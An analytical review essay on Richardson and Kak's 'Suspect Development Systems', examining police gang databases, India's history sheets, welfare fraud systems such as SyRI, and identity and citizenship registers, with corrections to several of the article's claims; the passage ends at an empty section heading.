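# "Suspect Development Systems": Rashida Richardson and Amba Kak on government databases that mark people as suspect

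## What a suspect development system is and how to recognize one

A suspect development system is a technology for storing or analyzing information that institutions use to single people out as dangerous, dishonest or undeserving, and that exposes those people to closer surveillance, worse treatment or the loss of services. Rashida Richardson and Amba Kak, two scholars of technology policy, set out the idea in a 2022 law review article, *Suspect Development Systems*. The category includes predictive software, but the article mostly covers the simpler lists and registers that police forces, welfare offices and immigration authorities keep. Richardson and Kak think the debate about artificial intelligence has largely overlooked these databases, although they do similar harm. They offer a definition for identifying such systems and a framework of fifteen features for examining them, which they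 developed from police databases in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

### The Phoenix protesters

Richardson and Kak open with an example from Phoenix, Arizona. On October 17, 2020, a small group marched through the city center against police violence, dressed in black and carrying umbrellas to hide their faces. Police arrested eighteen people, including a man who had only come downtown to take photographs. Ten days later, a grand jury indicted fifteen of them on charges that included assisting a criminal street gang, a felony that carries four to ten years in prison. The gang they were accused of assisting, "ACAB" (short for the protest chant "All Cops Are Bastards"), did not exist.

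Arizona law made it easy to invent the gang, because an officer could classify someone as a gang member if they met two of seven criteria, which included clothing, tattoos and "any other indicators". According to ABC15's *'Prime for abuse'*, the local television investigation on which Richardson and Kak rely, a police sergeant testified that the protesters met three: their chant was self-proclamation, black was the gang's color, and their umbrellas were part of a uniform. Officers then filled in gang membership cards on seventeen protesters, to be entered in GangNet, the state's gang database.

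Richardson and Kak are wrong to write that police "surreptitiously added" the protesters to that database. Only the Arizona Department of Public Safety may register a new gang in GangNet, and on February 25, 2021 it refused to register the protesters, telling Phoenix police that the group did not meet the criteria. ABC15 updated its report to include the refusal. The refusal is also in the law firm Ballard Spahr's investigation, on the same pages that Richardson and Kak cite for the invention of the gang. City manager Zuercher attached that investigation to a memorandum, *Gang-Related Summary* (2021).

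The slip matters because the case is meant to show what a loosely governed database lets officials do. The case does show that a sergeant could label protesters a gang based on a slogan, a color and some umbrellas, and that one check outside the police department worked. It is hard to tell how reliable that check was, because the refusal came thirteen days after prosecutors, with reporters on the story, had announced that they would drop the case, and the Ballard Spahr team could not establish when police had submitted the cards. The harm to the protesters came from the criminal charges. A judge dismissed the gang counts in June 2021, and a disciplinary panel later suspended the lead prosecutor, April Sponsel, for two years. The state supreme court upheld the suspension, finding that Sponsel had "knowingly" violated the duty to act in good faith, according to ABC15's *AZ Supreme Court releases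 decision upholding protest prosecutor's suspension*.

### Why databases draw less attention than AI

Richardson and Kak made the argument before the article, in a September 2020 essay for Slate's Future Tense, *It's Time for a Reckoning About This Foundational Piece of Police Technology*. Richardson was then directing policy research at the AI Now Institute, which was part of New York University at the time. A 77-page draft of the article, *Suspect Development Systems* (Richardson and Kak, 2021), is dated June 1, 2021. The final version appeared in 2022 in the *University of Michigan Journal of Law Reform* (volume 55, page 813). By then, according to her curriculum vitae, Richardson had moved into government, first at the White House science office and then at the Federal Trade Commission.

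The Slate essay appeared a few months after the murder of George Floyd, when facial recognition and predictive policing faced heavy criticism and Santa Cruz, California, had just banned predictive policing. Richardson and Kak pointed out that critics had overlooked criminal intelligence databases, in which police record people they think should be watched because they may have committed a crime or may commit one. These databases hold predictions about people, even if no software made the predictions, whereas investigative databases help solve crimes that have already happened.

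Richardson and Kak argue that most writing on the subject treats databases as passive raw material for more sophisticated systems. Their Slate essay compares the two. A judge may deny bail because a gang database names the defendant or because a risk assessment tool gives the defendant a high score, and it is hard to see a difference in function between the database and the tool. But they differ in law. Algorithmic accountability rules, which are meant to make users of data-driven systems answer for their effects, cover only what meets their definitions of "AI" or "automated decision system". A list that officers type in by hand can fall outside both definitions.

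Richardson and Kak use Chicago as an example. They write that the city's police gave up a predictive policing program "in response to public criticism" and then announced a revamped gang database "to minimal outcry". The predictive program, which had run since 2012, scored everyone arrested in the previous four years on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot within the next eighteen months. By July 2018 it had scored 399,412 people. A 2019 audit of the gang records counted 134,242 people, about 95 percent of them Black or Latino.

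Both halves of the article's contrast need qualifying. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) dates the end of the program to November 1, 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. The department had no plan to continue without the money, and it had never obtained the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology, whose researchers calculated the scores. Criticism may well have played a part, but the program was about to stall anyway. The gang database did meet opposition. Opponents of the old one sued in 2018, and neighborhood organizers objected to the replacement when the police proposed it, according to Audacy's *Community Leaders Oppose Chicago Police Gang Database Revamp*. They won in September 2023, when the city's police oversight commission voted unanimously to scrap the new system (WTTW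 News, *Police Oversight Board Votes to Permanently Scrap New Chicago Gang Database*, 2023).

The Inspector General's findings do, however, considerably support the larger claim that the score and the list served the same function. One version of the model used gang affiliation as an input, and officers confused having a score with being on a gang list. About 16 percent of the people with scores in that version were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share at about 95 percent, and an intelligence officer told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that everyone with a score was a gang member.

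### The definition, condition by condition

Richardson and Kak define a suspect development system as an information technology that government or private actors use to manage "vague or often immeasurable social risks" based on real or presumed social conditions, such as violence, corruption or substance abuse. To qualify, the technology must also subject the people it targets to "greater suspicion, differential treatment, and punitive and exclusionary outcomes".

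The requirement of an information technology excludes little beyond suspicion that nobody has recorded, such as an officer's hunch about a street corner. Richardson and Kak deliberately set no technical threshold, since they think that ranking systems from primitive to advanced has let databases escape notice. Paper registers therefore count as much as software does. Indian police stations still keep history sheets, largely on paper, which put a person under surveillance as a habitual offender or "bad character". The colonial registers that preceded them graded suspects in red or black ink.

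Social risk is the more important condition. In a footnote that draws on the sociologists Richard Ericson and Kevin Haggerty, Richardson and Kak explain that it has no universal definition, and that each institution decides for itself what counts as a danger and who poses it. Gang membership is the model case, as the umbrellas in Phoenix suggest. Predictive policing, which they call a clear example of a suspect development system, fits this condition less well, because whether a person is involved in a shooting within eighteen months is specific and can be counted. The case for including Chicago's program rests on what police did with the scores. District commanders could use them to help choose people for a program of enhanced prosecution aimed at those with a "high propensity toward violent, gang-related crime", which is much vaguer and harder to measure.

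The outcome condition is easiest to see in India. A person with a history sheet can expect regular police visits at home, a greater chance of arrest, and worse decisions on bail and sentencing. Police may open a history sheet on someone with no criminal record. In Chicago, people who received an official warning because of their score could face harsher charges the next time police arrested them, even if they had no convictions.

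Richardson and Kak say that driver's license databases, school assignment algorithms, and software that charges online shoppers different prices are not suspect development systems. They do not give their reasons, but the conditions suggest some. A school assignment algorithm allocates places, and a pricing algorithm estimates what a customer will pay. Either may be unfair, but neither classifies anyone as a danger. Driver's license databases are a closer case, because a licensing office does manage a risk, bad driving, and does punish people by suspending their licenses. They seem to be excluded because the risk is specific and the grounds can be checked, such as whether a driver failed the test.

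### Being listed, being left out, and "discipline"

Gang databases harm people whose names police enter, but some other systems harm people by leaving them out. If a government maintains that its national identity database covers everybody (India's Aadhaar is the best-known case), a person missing from it starts to look like a foreigner, a fraudster or a security risk, and may also lose food rations or other services. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to look for the people who are absent as well as those on the list. This makes the category far wider, and it doesn't quite fit the word "targeted". Richardson and Kak write that omission "can often be deliberate", but often it will not be, and a clerical error can drop people from a register without anyone having targeted them.

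The article's subtitle, *Databasing Marginality and Enforcing Discipline*, uses "discipline" in a sense that goes back to the philosopher Michel Foucault and that Richardson and Kak take from the legal scholar Dean Spade's *Normal Life* (2015). Disciplinary power works by watching, classifying and correcting people, who come to adjust their behavior because they know they are being watched. London's Gangs Matrix, a police database that listed and scored suspected gang members, is a fair example. Officers watched the people in it more closely and sent them deterrent messages, or "nudges", to leave gang life.

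Spade also writes about population management, a kind of power in which government programs with apparently neutral rules end up defining who belongs to the nation and who is a "drain" on it or a "threat" to it. The passage that Richardson and Kak quote from the book seems to describe this more than discipline. Population management also fits their identity and welfare examples better, since a family that loses its rations over a missing record has no behavior to correct.

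Michael Rich's work on "automated suspicion algorithms" and Margaret Hu's on "big data blacklisting", both of which the article dates to 2016, supply legal frameworks for statistical tools that pick out people for extra scrutiny or restrictions. Richardson and Kak start with the agency rather than the tool. In many of the systems they studied, an official decides who is suspicious, influenced by departmental habit, loose legal criteria and local politics, and the computer (if there is one) stores the result. In Phoenix, for example, an investigator in the prosecutor's office, not an algorithm, proposed by email that the protesters were a gang. The three categories overlap, since a predictive policing program belongs in all of them, but Rich's and Hu's frameworks alone would give a lawyer little to say about a paper register or a gang card filled in by hand.

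### Where the definition strains

The outcome condition causes the most difficulty because, read strictly, it means that nobody can classify a system until it has hurt someone. Yet Richardson and Kak offer their framework to agencies still deciding whether to build one, and their summary of the article, *Databasing Marginality & Enforcing Discipline*, recommends it for technologies "still under development". The two positions are consistent only if "subjects" means something like "will probably subject", judging by the record of similar systems elsewhere. That is a sensible reading, and a city planning a gang database has plenty of such records to consult. Richardson and Kak do not state it, though, and a vendor fighting the label would certainly point out the omission.

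The definition also doesn't consider whether a system is justified, so calling something a suspect development system doesn't settle whether it should exist. Thomas Mills, a deputy chief of the Chicago police, told a city council committee in 2021 that officers needed to know people's gang affiliations to prevent "retaliatory violence". Anthony Driver, who led the commission that ended the database, told WTTW News that there was no evidence it had ever made the city safer. The database fits the definition whichever of them was right, because the people on it came under greater suspicion. The article's own examples of criminal intelligence databases include sex offender registries and prescription drug monitoring programs, which many people who would abolish gang lists would want to keep.

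"Vague social risk" has no obvious limit. If every institution defines its own risks and private actors count too, a shop's file on customers it bans for returning too many goods is arguably a suspect development system.

The driver's license database shows how unstable the boundary can be. Suppose immigration police begin to search it for people to deport. The records are the same, but officers now use them to manage a supposed risk, and the people they find may be detained. In their summary, Richardson and Kak refer to technologies "constructed to manage" social risks, which would exclude the license database because nobody built it for that purpose. In the published article they write only "used", which would include the database, at least while immigration police are searching it.

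The published wording is better because purposes drift. This happened in Chicago, where several senior officers believed that the risk scores existed only to steer people toward social services, while the department's directives also tied them to prosecution and gang enforcement. The drawback is that no one can classify a database once and for all. The term applies to a particular use of a database, so the same database may qualify at one agency and not at another.

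Richardson and Kak's reply to much of this is that the term is "a deliberately normative category", meant to direct attention to what a system does to people, with the technical means "secondary". They can also point out that the alternatives are no more precise: there is no agreed definition of AI either, yet legislators write laws that use the word. This seems to me a good defense of the category as a way of looking at these systems, and it explains why a card index and a machine-learning model can belong together. It is less help to someone drafting a statute, who has to tell an agency in advance whether its database falls under the law. The drafter would need to name the risks in question and replace proven harm with harm that the agency could have foreseen.

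## How to examine a police database: the fifteen features

The framework in *Suspect Development Systems* comes from three sets of police records: London's Gangs Matrix, at least six state and local gang databases in the United States, and surveillance registers in at least five Indian states. Richardson and Kak worked mostly from documents, such as audits, police manuals, campaigners' reports and court rulings. They also interviewed a few Indian lawyers, but they cite no interviews with police. They sorted their findings into five categories of three features each.

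| Category | Features |
|---|---|
| Technical | Classification of people; linking and search; statistical output |
| Legal | Vague criteria; severe consequences; weak oversight |
| Political economy | Private profit; administrative opacity; a supply of cheap labor |
| Organizational | Front-line discretion; duplicate local systems; records that justify past policing |
| Social | Origins in crisis; media panic; public participation |

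Richardson and Kak say that the list is not exhaustive and that the features affect one another. They don't say how many features a system must have or which matter most, so the framework provides questions about a system rather than a way to score it.

### Technical features

At its simplest, a police database sorts people under labels such as "gang member" or "habitual offender". A record may hold someone's photograph, address, race, religion, tattoos, marital status and known associates. Software does not always replace paper, and many officers in California were reluctant to copy their paper files into CalGang, the state's shared gang database.

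Software makes it much easier to connect records. CalGang has more than two hundred data fields for each person and can draw a diagram of someone's gang associates out to three levels. If everybody had ten associates and none overlapped, a search for one man would bring up 1,110 other people. Richardson and Kak write that CalGang uses colors to show degrees of risk, but the chapter by Stacey Leyton that they cite describes colors that show which gang each associate belongs to. Police departments also share their records. Bonsu and Clarno (2018), in *Tracked and Targeted*, a report prepared in conversation with campaigners against Chicago's gang database, found that hundreds of thousands of police officers in Illinois and neighboring states could consult the city's records directly.

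The Gangs Matrix goes further and gives each person a "harm score". Citing a 2018 Amnesty International report, Richardson and Kak list the inputs as past arrests, convictions, intelligence about violence or access to weapons, and social media and other informal sources. An algorithm turns these into a score with a red, amber or green label. Police rank the scores within each of London's thirty-two boroughs and prioritize the top ten people in each for enforcement, about 320 across the city.

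The Metropolitan Police have not disclosed the criteria or their weights. Some accounts suggest that the score depends on the crimes a person was involved in over three years, with serious and recent ones counting for more. Without the weights, nobody labeled red can find out whether an unproven tip counted as much as a conviction. Because the police rank people by borough, they can also prioritize someone with a lower score over someone with a higher score elsewhere. If the tenth-highest score in a quiet borough is 20 and the eleventh-highest in a violent one is 60, police would prioritize the person with 20.

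The harm score is good evidence for Richardson and Kak's view that databases and algorithms are not separate kinds of thing. Their figure of 3,000 to 4,000 people on the Matrix at any given time was out of date when they published. The list had shrunk from a peak of 3,811 names in August 2017 to 2,305 by February 2021, according to Police Professional's *More than 1,000 young black Londoners removed from police gang database* (2021).

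### Legal features: who gets listed

Richardson and Kak cite a study that found only fifteen American states define a gang member by statute, and five of those definitions are fairly generic. Much therefore depends on what officers notice in the street. Type Investigations (2016) described how sheriff's deputies in California filled in cards during street interviews, recording who was with whom, and typically added people to CalGang because of tattoos, clothing or their own admission. When the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) audited its entries in 2019, the most common reason for listing someone was "frequenting gang areas". The second most common was being seen with documented gang members, so a teenager could meet both criteria by walking home through such an area with a listed brother.

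Chicago's criteria were circular as well as vague. Bonsu and Clarno report that one accepted proof of gang membership was that the department's own computer system already identified the person as a gang member.

Gang membership is hard for police to establish. Dermot Shea, then chief of detectives in New York, told the city council in 2018 that gangs' "lack of a defined structure" made it hard to document who belonged to them, and many researchers also describe street gangs as loose and fluid. A strict definition would miss some members. But with membership this uncertain, any list of members will contain many mistakes, and looser criteria will probably add more.

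Richardson and Kak also argue that criteria for judging individuals can disguise a belief that whole groups are criminal. Their example is India, where the colonial government used the Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 to brand entire communities as criminal, keep records of their members and restrict their movements. After independence, several states adopted habitual offender laws in its place. Richardson and Kak quote the historian Mark Brown, who reports that critics dismissed the change as "window dressing".

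The newer laws are much stricter on paper, generally requiring three convictions before police open a history sheet. But police typically get those convictions under the "bad livelihood" sections of the criminal procedure code, which apply to "suspicious persons" and require no earlier criminal record. A magistrate can demand a bond for good behavior, which poor people often cannot pay, and police then use the failure to pay as a reason to keep the person on the register. An Indian court said in 2018 that police seemed to be bringing such cases "just to open the history sheet".

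Some states have no habitual offender law and rely on police orders or prison manuals, which can be even vaguer. Madhya Pradesh's 1987 prison manual allows officials to classify someone as a habitual criminal merely for belonging to a former criminal tribe. In New Delhi, officers told a researcher that some communities were "still criminal", but that police now targeted their members as individuals. This part of the framework is the best documented, because Richardson and Kak trace the old category through statutes, manuals and court rulings to what officers say today.

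### Legal features: consequences and oversight

Being listed can have serious consequences, even when the grounds are weak. Police and judges use the databases, as do prosecutors when drawing up charges and prison staff when deciding where to house people. Schools, public housing authorities and immigration officials may also receive the information. In India, a history sheet can make it harder to get a passport or a job. Listing also tends to produce records that seem to justify it, because police watch listed people closely and so record more encounters with them.

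The consequences sometimes fall on whole groups. According to a lawyer whom Kak interviewed, police classified two hundred activists as habitual offenders after the Bhima Koregaon protests against caste violence, although most had no criminal record. In Britain, prosecutors can use gang membership to support a "joint enterprise" case, in which several people answer for one crime. The UK Supreme Court ruled in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing the crime is only evidence of intent, so Richardson and Kak overstate how easy these cases are when they write that prosecutors need only prove that a defendant foresaw it.

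American courts usually get involved too late to examine the decision to list someone. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so a judge can ask whether an officer had good reason to stop or search a person, but adding a name to a database is generally neither a search nor a seizure. If an officer later stops the person, the court examines the stop and may never consider the listing or the months of surveillance that followed it. Most people on a gang list also have no way of knowing they are on it, so they can't challenge it.

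In *Gang Policing*, the legal scholar K. Babe Howell (2015) argues that New York police took advantage of this gap, turning to gangs as they were losing the fight over stop-and-frisk, the mass stopping and searching of pedestrians. About 94 percent of those stops had ended without an arrest, and in 2013 a federal court found that the department's practice violated the Constitution. In October 2012 police had announced Operation Crew Cut, a campaign against loosely organized groups of young people, and within two years they quadrupled the size of the gang division. The department transferred 300 officers to the division, more than the 264 gang-motivated crimes it recorded in the 2013 fiscal year.

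These figures make it hard to believe that gang crime alone explains the expansion, although police also count "gang-related" incidents, not just "gang-motivated" ones. The motive is less certain because police announced the campaign the year before the court ruled. Howell has to assume that they expected to lose, which is plausible given the political pressure they were already under. Whatever the motive was, she is right that a secret list, unlike a stop, usually gives a judge nothing to review.

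Indian courts have reviewed individual entries. In 2008 the Madras High Court heard the case of a woman whom police wanted to watch because she was unmarried and "always found fashionably dressed without any income". The court found that the supervising officer had "acted in a mechanical fashion" in approving this. But people can't contest a history sheet they don't know about, and in 1981 India's Supreme Court allowed police to keep entries confidential if a superintendent reasonably believes that the person is a habitual offender or receives stolen goods.

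### Political economy features

CalGang's design became the template for GangNet, the commercial product that Arizona used in the Phoenix case. In a more direct example of profit, Indian officials reportedly planned to charge companies to use the national police database for background checks. But private profit does little to explain the Gangs Matrix, because the Metropolitan Police developed its scoring algorithm themselves, and Richardson and Kak acknowledge that the British government built most of its own police information systems.

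Richardson and Kak use "administrative opacity" to mean a "deliberate strategy" of controlling information to avoid scrutiny, an idea they take from the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom. New York's gang database fits this definition well enough, because police do not notify the people on it and the listing does not appear on a person's rap sheet. London's Gangs Matrix is a less clear example. In 2018 Britain's data protection regulator found that it seriously breached data protection law. Richardson and Kak infer that inconsistent policies and informal practices had given the public a distorted picture of how it worked. That sounds at least as much like muddle as strategy. The difference matters for reform because clearer procedures may fix muddle but will not stop officials who want to hide something.

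The claim about labor is the weakest of the fifteen. Richardson and Kak argue that these databases speed up criminalization and imprisonment, which creates a pool of people who must accept exploitative work, either in prison or afterwards. They rely mainly on general scholarship on prisons and the fact that the US Constitution permits forced labor as punishment for a crime. They do not follow anyone from a gang list into a prison job, or show that an employer or agency wanted a database for this purpose. The claim that a police label makes decent work harder to find is much more plausible, but that effect doesn't explain why anyone built the database.

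### Organizational features

Patrol officers do most of their work unsupervised, even though police forces look like strict hierarchies. Their choices determine who ends up in a database. In India, one police order allows officers to open a history sheet after a single conviction, even though High Courts have held that an isolated crime does not amount to a habit. CalGang had detailed guidelines to limit officers' discretion, but the California State Auditor (2016) found that the database had no basis in state law, received no state oversight, and was not governed in a way that ensured police respected people's privacy rights.

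Databases that look centralized can also be many local ones. Each London borough had its own practices for adding people to the Gangs Matrix and removing them, and officers could see only their own borough's records. If a listed person moved to another borough, the old borough was supposed to pass the information on. Police departments in California could all view CalGang's central records, but some also kept informal systems, which did not always match.

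Richardson and Kak use Los Angeles to show how this defeats oversight. The LAPD's first audit of its CalGang entries, in 2019, found 95 percent compliance with most of the database's policy objectives. Less than a year later, in July 2020, California's attorney general reported significant misuse and blocked other agencies from using the LAPD's records, which made up nearly a quarter of the database. The department withdrew from CalGang permanently.

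The main lesson of that case may concern false source documents rather than decentralization. Criminal Legal News reported in 2020 that the police chief wanted to fire an officer for falsifying records that labeled innocent people as gang members. CalGang is a "pointer system", in which each entry refers to a source document such as an interview card. An auditor who checks the entry against the card will find that they match, even if the officer invented the card's contents. Merging the local systems would not have solved this. Someone would have had to compare the cards with independent evidence, such as body-camera video, or ask the people described in them.

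False cards are an extreme form of the last organizational feature, the use of records to justify what police have already done. Honest officers can do something similar, since they know which boxes are on the form and may ask questions to fill them. A New York report that Richardson and Kak cite described police pursuing gang-labeled people for offenses as minor as jaywalking, then using the resulting records to support serious charges. In 2020 the Madras High Court called one history sheet, opened without cause, a "shortcut method" of meeting police targets.

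### Social features

The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the riots of August 2011, which the government blamed on gangs. Richardson and Kak object that 81 percent of those arrested were not identified as gang members. That figure is correct for London but not for the "nationwide" riots they describe. The Home Office's *An overview of recorded crimes and arrests resulting from disorder events* (2011) reports that police identified 19 percent of arrestees in London as gang members, but only 13 percent across the ten forces with the most disorder. The corrected figure, 87 percent, strengthens their argument. Most forces also thought that gang members, where they took part, had not played a pivotal role. These counts depend on the police labels that Richardson and Kak distrust, so the true share of gang members may well have been lower.

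The evidence that American databases originated in crises is weaker. Richardson and Kak connect gang databases, which date from the late 1980s, to the migration of Black Americans out of the South, the immigration reform of 1965 and the industrial decline that followed. These changes cover such a long period that almost any institution could be said to have begun after a major social change.

Politicians and the press help make the databases seem normal, partly by using words such as "habitual" and "prolific", which suggest long criminal records that many listed people do not have. In Mississippi, police arrested only Black people under the state's gang law between 2010 and 2017, although the state's association of gang investigators said 53 percent of verified gang members were white. Television can also make the databases seem normal. A 2020 episode of the CBS drama *Tommy* showed a Los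 Angeles police chief removing innocent people from the gang database, a few months before prosecutors charged three real LAPD officers with falsifying gang information.

The public also supplies names. Indian lawyers told Kak that police rely heavily on informants when deciding whom to register. They said that police in Madhya Pradesh coerce people from targeted communities into informing and may still target those informants later. Richardson and Kak also list neighborhood apps such as Nextdoor and Amazon's Ring Neighbors as sources, but give no example of someone being put on a gang list because of a tip from an app.

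### The case for gang databases, and the choice of cases

Police say that gang databases prevent violence. In an interview reported in *MPS defends life-saving gang database* (Hearty, 2018), Commander Jim Stokley of the Metropolitan Police said that the Gangs Matrix could "really save lives" by identifying likely victims as well as likely offenders. Officers needed at least two corroborating pieces of tested intelligence to add someone, and they had removed more than 4,000 names since 2012. The California Department of Justice (2025) says CalGang's purposes are officer safety and more efficient investigations.

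The Matrix included likely victims, which may explain why Amnesty found many people on it who had never been involved in violent crime. That doesn't justify putting victims on the same list as suspects, where other agencies could mistake one for the other. The 4,000 removals included people who had died or been deported, so they don't prove that the list was carefully corrected.

There is some independent support for the police view. In a 2018 review, the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, concluded that the Matrix helped reduce offending and victimization, but recommended a comprehensive overhaul. Richardson and Kak cite the review for complaints that the wrong people were on the list, but do not mention its favorable finding. The Mayor later noted that gang violence was a small part of London's violent crime but accounted for 81 percent of shootings. Even if police apply the "gang" label too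 freely, that is a serious problem for them to manage, and Richardson and Kak say little about how to do so without a list.

Densley and Pyrooz (2020) take a more measured approach to the dispute in *The Matrix in Context*. Drawing on gang legislation, surveys of young people, police records and earlier research, they distinguish criticism of the databases' validity from criticism based on civil liberties. The distinction is useful because a list can name the right people and still expose them to unfair treatment. Stricter evidence requirements would address validity, while protecting civil liberties calls for notice, appeals and limits on sharing. Densley also questions the politics behind the Matrix. In *An introduction to gangs and serious youth violence in the United Kingdom*, Densley, Deuchar and Harding (2020) write that the 2011 riots were "wrongly pinned on gangs".

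Richardson and Kak say they picked countries at different stages in their use of these systems, but the databases they discuss most had already attracted lawsuits, critical audits or campaigns. Finding the same fifteen features in notorious systems does not show which features cause the harm. A well-run database might also have link diagrams, local data entry and a crisis in its past. Richardson and Kak do not examine a sex offender registry, for example, which people generally enter because of a conviction rather than an officer's impression. Comparing one with a gang list would have helped show how much of the damage comes from vague criteria.

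Researchers could also compare agencies that use the same database. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on the California Gang Database*, Pyrooz and Densley (2025) analyzed 103,840 CalGang records that 222 agencies entered between 2017 and 2022. Of the people listed, 66 percent were Hispanic and 23 percent were Black. Differences between the agencies' records could help separate the effects of local police practice from those of the software.

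## Applying the framework to welfare, identity and citizenship databases

Richardson and Kak built their framework from police records, but they think it works equally well for databases kept by welfare offices, identity agencies and immigration authorities. They base this partly on the history of welfare, which governments once presented as a way of including people. As budgets tightened, many governments began treating claimants as possible cheats and using the records that offices kept to pay people to catch fraud instead.

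### Welfare

The welfare example closest to a gang database is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits and taxes. Agencies such as municipalities and the tax authority could ask the social affairs minister to link their files on the residents of an area. The files could cover seventeen categories of data, including work, tax and housing records. According to The Hague District Court (2020), a risk model gave people points for each warning sign, with more points for less probable signs, and anyone above a fixed threshold became a potential hit. Analysts removed obvious errors, and the ministry then issued a "risk report" naming the person as worth investigating. The ministry could keep the report for two years without telling the person.

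Richardson and Kak write that SyRI used deep learning and data mining, but the court judgment they cite does not support this. The campaigners who brought the case alleged it, and the government replied that SyRI compared existing records using "a simple decision tree". The court found no sign that SyRI used deep learning or data mining, although the law allowed both. It could not check because the government kept the model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behavior. Richardson and Kak's argument doesn't need deep learning, since a suspect is just as unable to answer an accusation based on a secret decision tree.

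Richardson and Kak are more accurate about where the government used SyRI. They say it was only in municipalities with many poor, migrant and minority residents. At the hearing, the government confirmed that it had applied SyRI only to "problem districts", which were often single neighborhoods, such as Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam. The court did not think this targeting was necessarily disproportionate. It was concerned that a model using so much data might link fraud to low income or an immigrant background, and that nobody outside the government could tell whether it did.

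The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, but it struck down the SyRI legislation for breaching the right to private life. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019, and the government did not appeal.

Britain's Universal Credit is a weaker example. It merged six benefits into one monthly payment, which people are expected to claim online. Public libraries and charities ended up helping those who couldn't. The system calculates payments automatically from earnings data. Of the millions of transactions each month, 2 percent were wrong, and fifty civil servants worked full time correcting them. Errors and sudden cuts pushed some claimants into debt.

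Richardson and Kak also blame Universal Credit for an extra stage of appeal. Claimants used to go straight to an independent tribunal, but now they must first ask the department to reconsider, and officials have lost requests or discouraged people from continuing. This stage is an obstacle, but it did not result from the database, since the government introduced the rule in 2013 and applied it that year to its other main benefits, including those still on older systems.

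Idaho used a formula in a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet to set, and sometimes end, Medicaid benefits for people with developmental disabilities. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's method violated due process. Richardson and Kak use the case to show that crude software can do serious damage. But Idaho was only allocating money and did not suspect these people of anything, so the formula is closer to the school assignment algorithms that Richardson and Kak exclude. Universal Credit is an intermediate case because it punishes claimants who break its conditions, but many of the harms Richardson and Kak describe come from bad administration rather than suspicion.

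The framework's question about private profit is more useful here than for the Gangs Matrix. Indiana gave IBM a $1.3 billion contract to automate decisions about who could receive welfare, then canceled it, and a judge later found that IBM owed the state $78 million.

### National identity systems

India launched Aadhaar in 2009 and has enrolled more than a billion people, giving each a number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. Problems usually arise after enrollment. To collect subsidized food, a person typically scans a fingerprint at a ration shop, and the device checks it against the central database. The check can fail because manual work has worn down the person's fingerprints, because the shop has no connection, or because nobody linked the family's ration card to the right number. A failed check does not distinguish these people from impostors, so a family entitled to food may go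 home without it.

The Indian government foresaw this and allowed "manual overrides", but shopkeepers often refused service anyway, which Richardson and Kak attribute to a lack of interest in overcoming technical errors. The shopkeepers may also have been protecting themselves. The government promoted biometric checks partly because it suspected them of stealing rations, so overriding the machine invited suspicion, and turning the customer away was probably safer.

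Kenya's Huduma Namba ("service number") took biometrics only once, at registration, and people could be shut out at that stage if they lacked the right papers. Kenya had for decades made it harder for certain ethnic groups to get those papers. Registration was officially voluntary, but Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, noted reports that the government was threatening to withdraw benefits and the vote from people who did not register.

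When campaigners challenged these systems in court, both governments answered that data protection law would deal with any risk. Richardson and Kak reject this. Such a law can require officials to store fingerprints securely and ask for consent, but those protections do not help a person who goes without food because their fingerprint fails to match. They add that procedural safeguards can make a system look legitimate while leaving exclusion and surveillance in place.

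Later events in Kenya mostly support Richardson and Kak's argument. In January 2020 the High Court allowed the project to continue only if the government adopted proper regulation, and in October 2021 it stopped the rollout of the Huduma card because officials had not assessed the data protection risks. Richardson and Kak do not mention the second ruling, though it came before their final version appeared. In 2023 the government introduced a successor, Maisha Namba. Judges suspended it twice but let it resume each time. Data protection law delayed the project for several years, but it did not decide who could get papers. President William Ruto addressed the cause of the exclusion more directly in February 2025, when he ended the extra vetting of applicants from border counties, many of them ethnic Somalis.

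The SyRI ruling weakens the broader claim that legal safeguards are often "cosmetic". The Hague court ended the system by relying on data protection principles, including transparency and limits on how much data the state may collect. Those principles worked because the harm was secret suspicion, which disclosure can reduce, but disclosure helps much less when a scanner rejects someone's fingerprint.

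### India's citizenship register

Richardson and Kak chose their two citizenship databases because neither was complete. They wanted to show that people could use the framework to predict a system's harms from its plans and local history.

The first is India's proposed National Register of Citizens, which would require everybody to prove citizenship with documents. Its announcement brought huge protests in December 2019, where some signs read "freedom from databases". Poor people, women and Dalits (the castes once called untouchable) are less likely to have the required documents. A parallel population register would let a local registrar mark even someone who had supplied every detail as a "doubtful" citizen, a term the rules leave undefined. Muslims had most to fear, because the Citizenship (Amendment) Act of 2019 offered migrants of six other religions from neighboring countries a route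 to citizenship.

As historical evidence, Richardson and Kak cite the state of Assam, where they say a similar exercise left "four million people rendered stateless". Both the number and the legal claim are wrong. Their source is a BBC report from July 2018, when officials published a draft list that omitted about four million names. The final list, published on August 31, 2019, omitted about 1.9 million. Being left off the list did not make anyone stateless. Two days after its publication, India's foreign ministry said that those left out kept their rights until they had exhausted their legal remedies, beginning with an appeal to a Foreigners Tribunal.

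That assurance offered less protection than it suggested, because people needed a formal rejection notice to appeal, and years later the authorities still had not issued the notices. During the final round of claims and objections, officials had also locked the biometric records of about 2.7 million people, who then could not get an Aadhaar number. The central government agreed to release some of the records only in August 2024. Richardson and Kak had predicted that linking a citizenship register to other databases would make the consequences of exclusion broader and more immediate, and the Assam case supports that prediction better than the figure they used.

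The national register had not begun by the end of 2025, but the government issued rules for the citizenship law in March 2024. Politicians had promoted the law as help for "persecuted minorities", although it did not mention persecution. The rules did not require applicants to prove persecution, a question Richardson and Kak had expected to be left to local officials.

In June 2025 the Election Commission began a revision of the voter rolls in Bihar that was similar to the register. Many voters had to produce documents to stay on the rolls, and the draft roll in August had about 6.5 million fewer names. The commission attributed the removals to deaths, moves and duplicates, while critics called the exercise a citizenship register under another name. Losing a vote is not the same as losing a nationality, but the burden of finding papers falls on much the same people.

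### HART and the US citizenship checks

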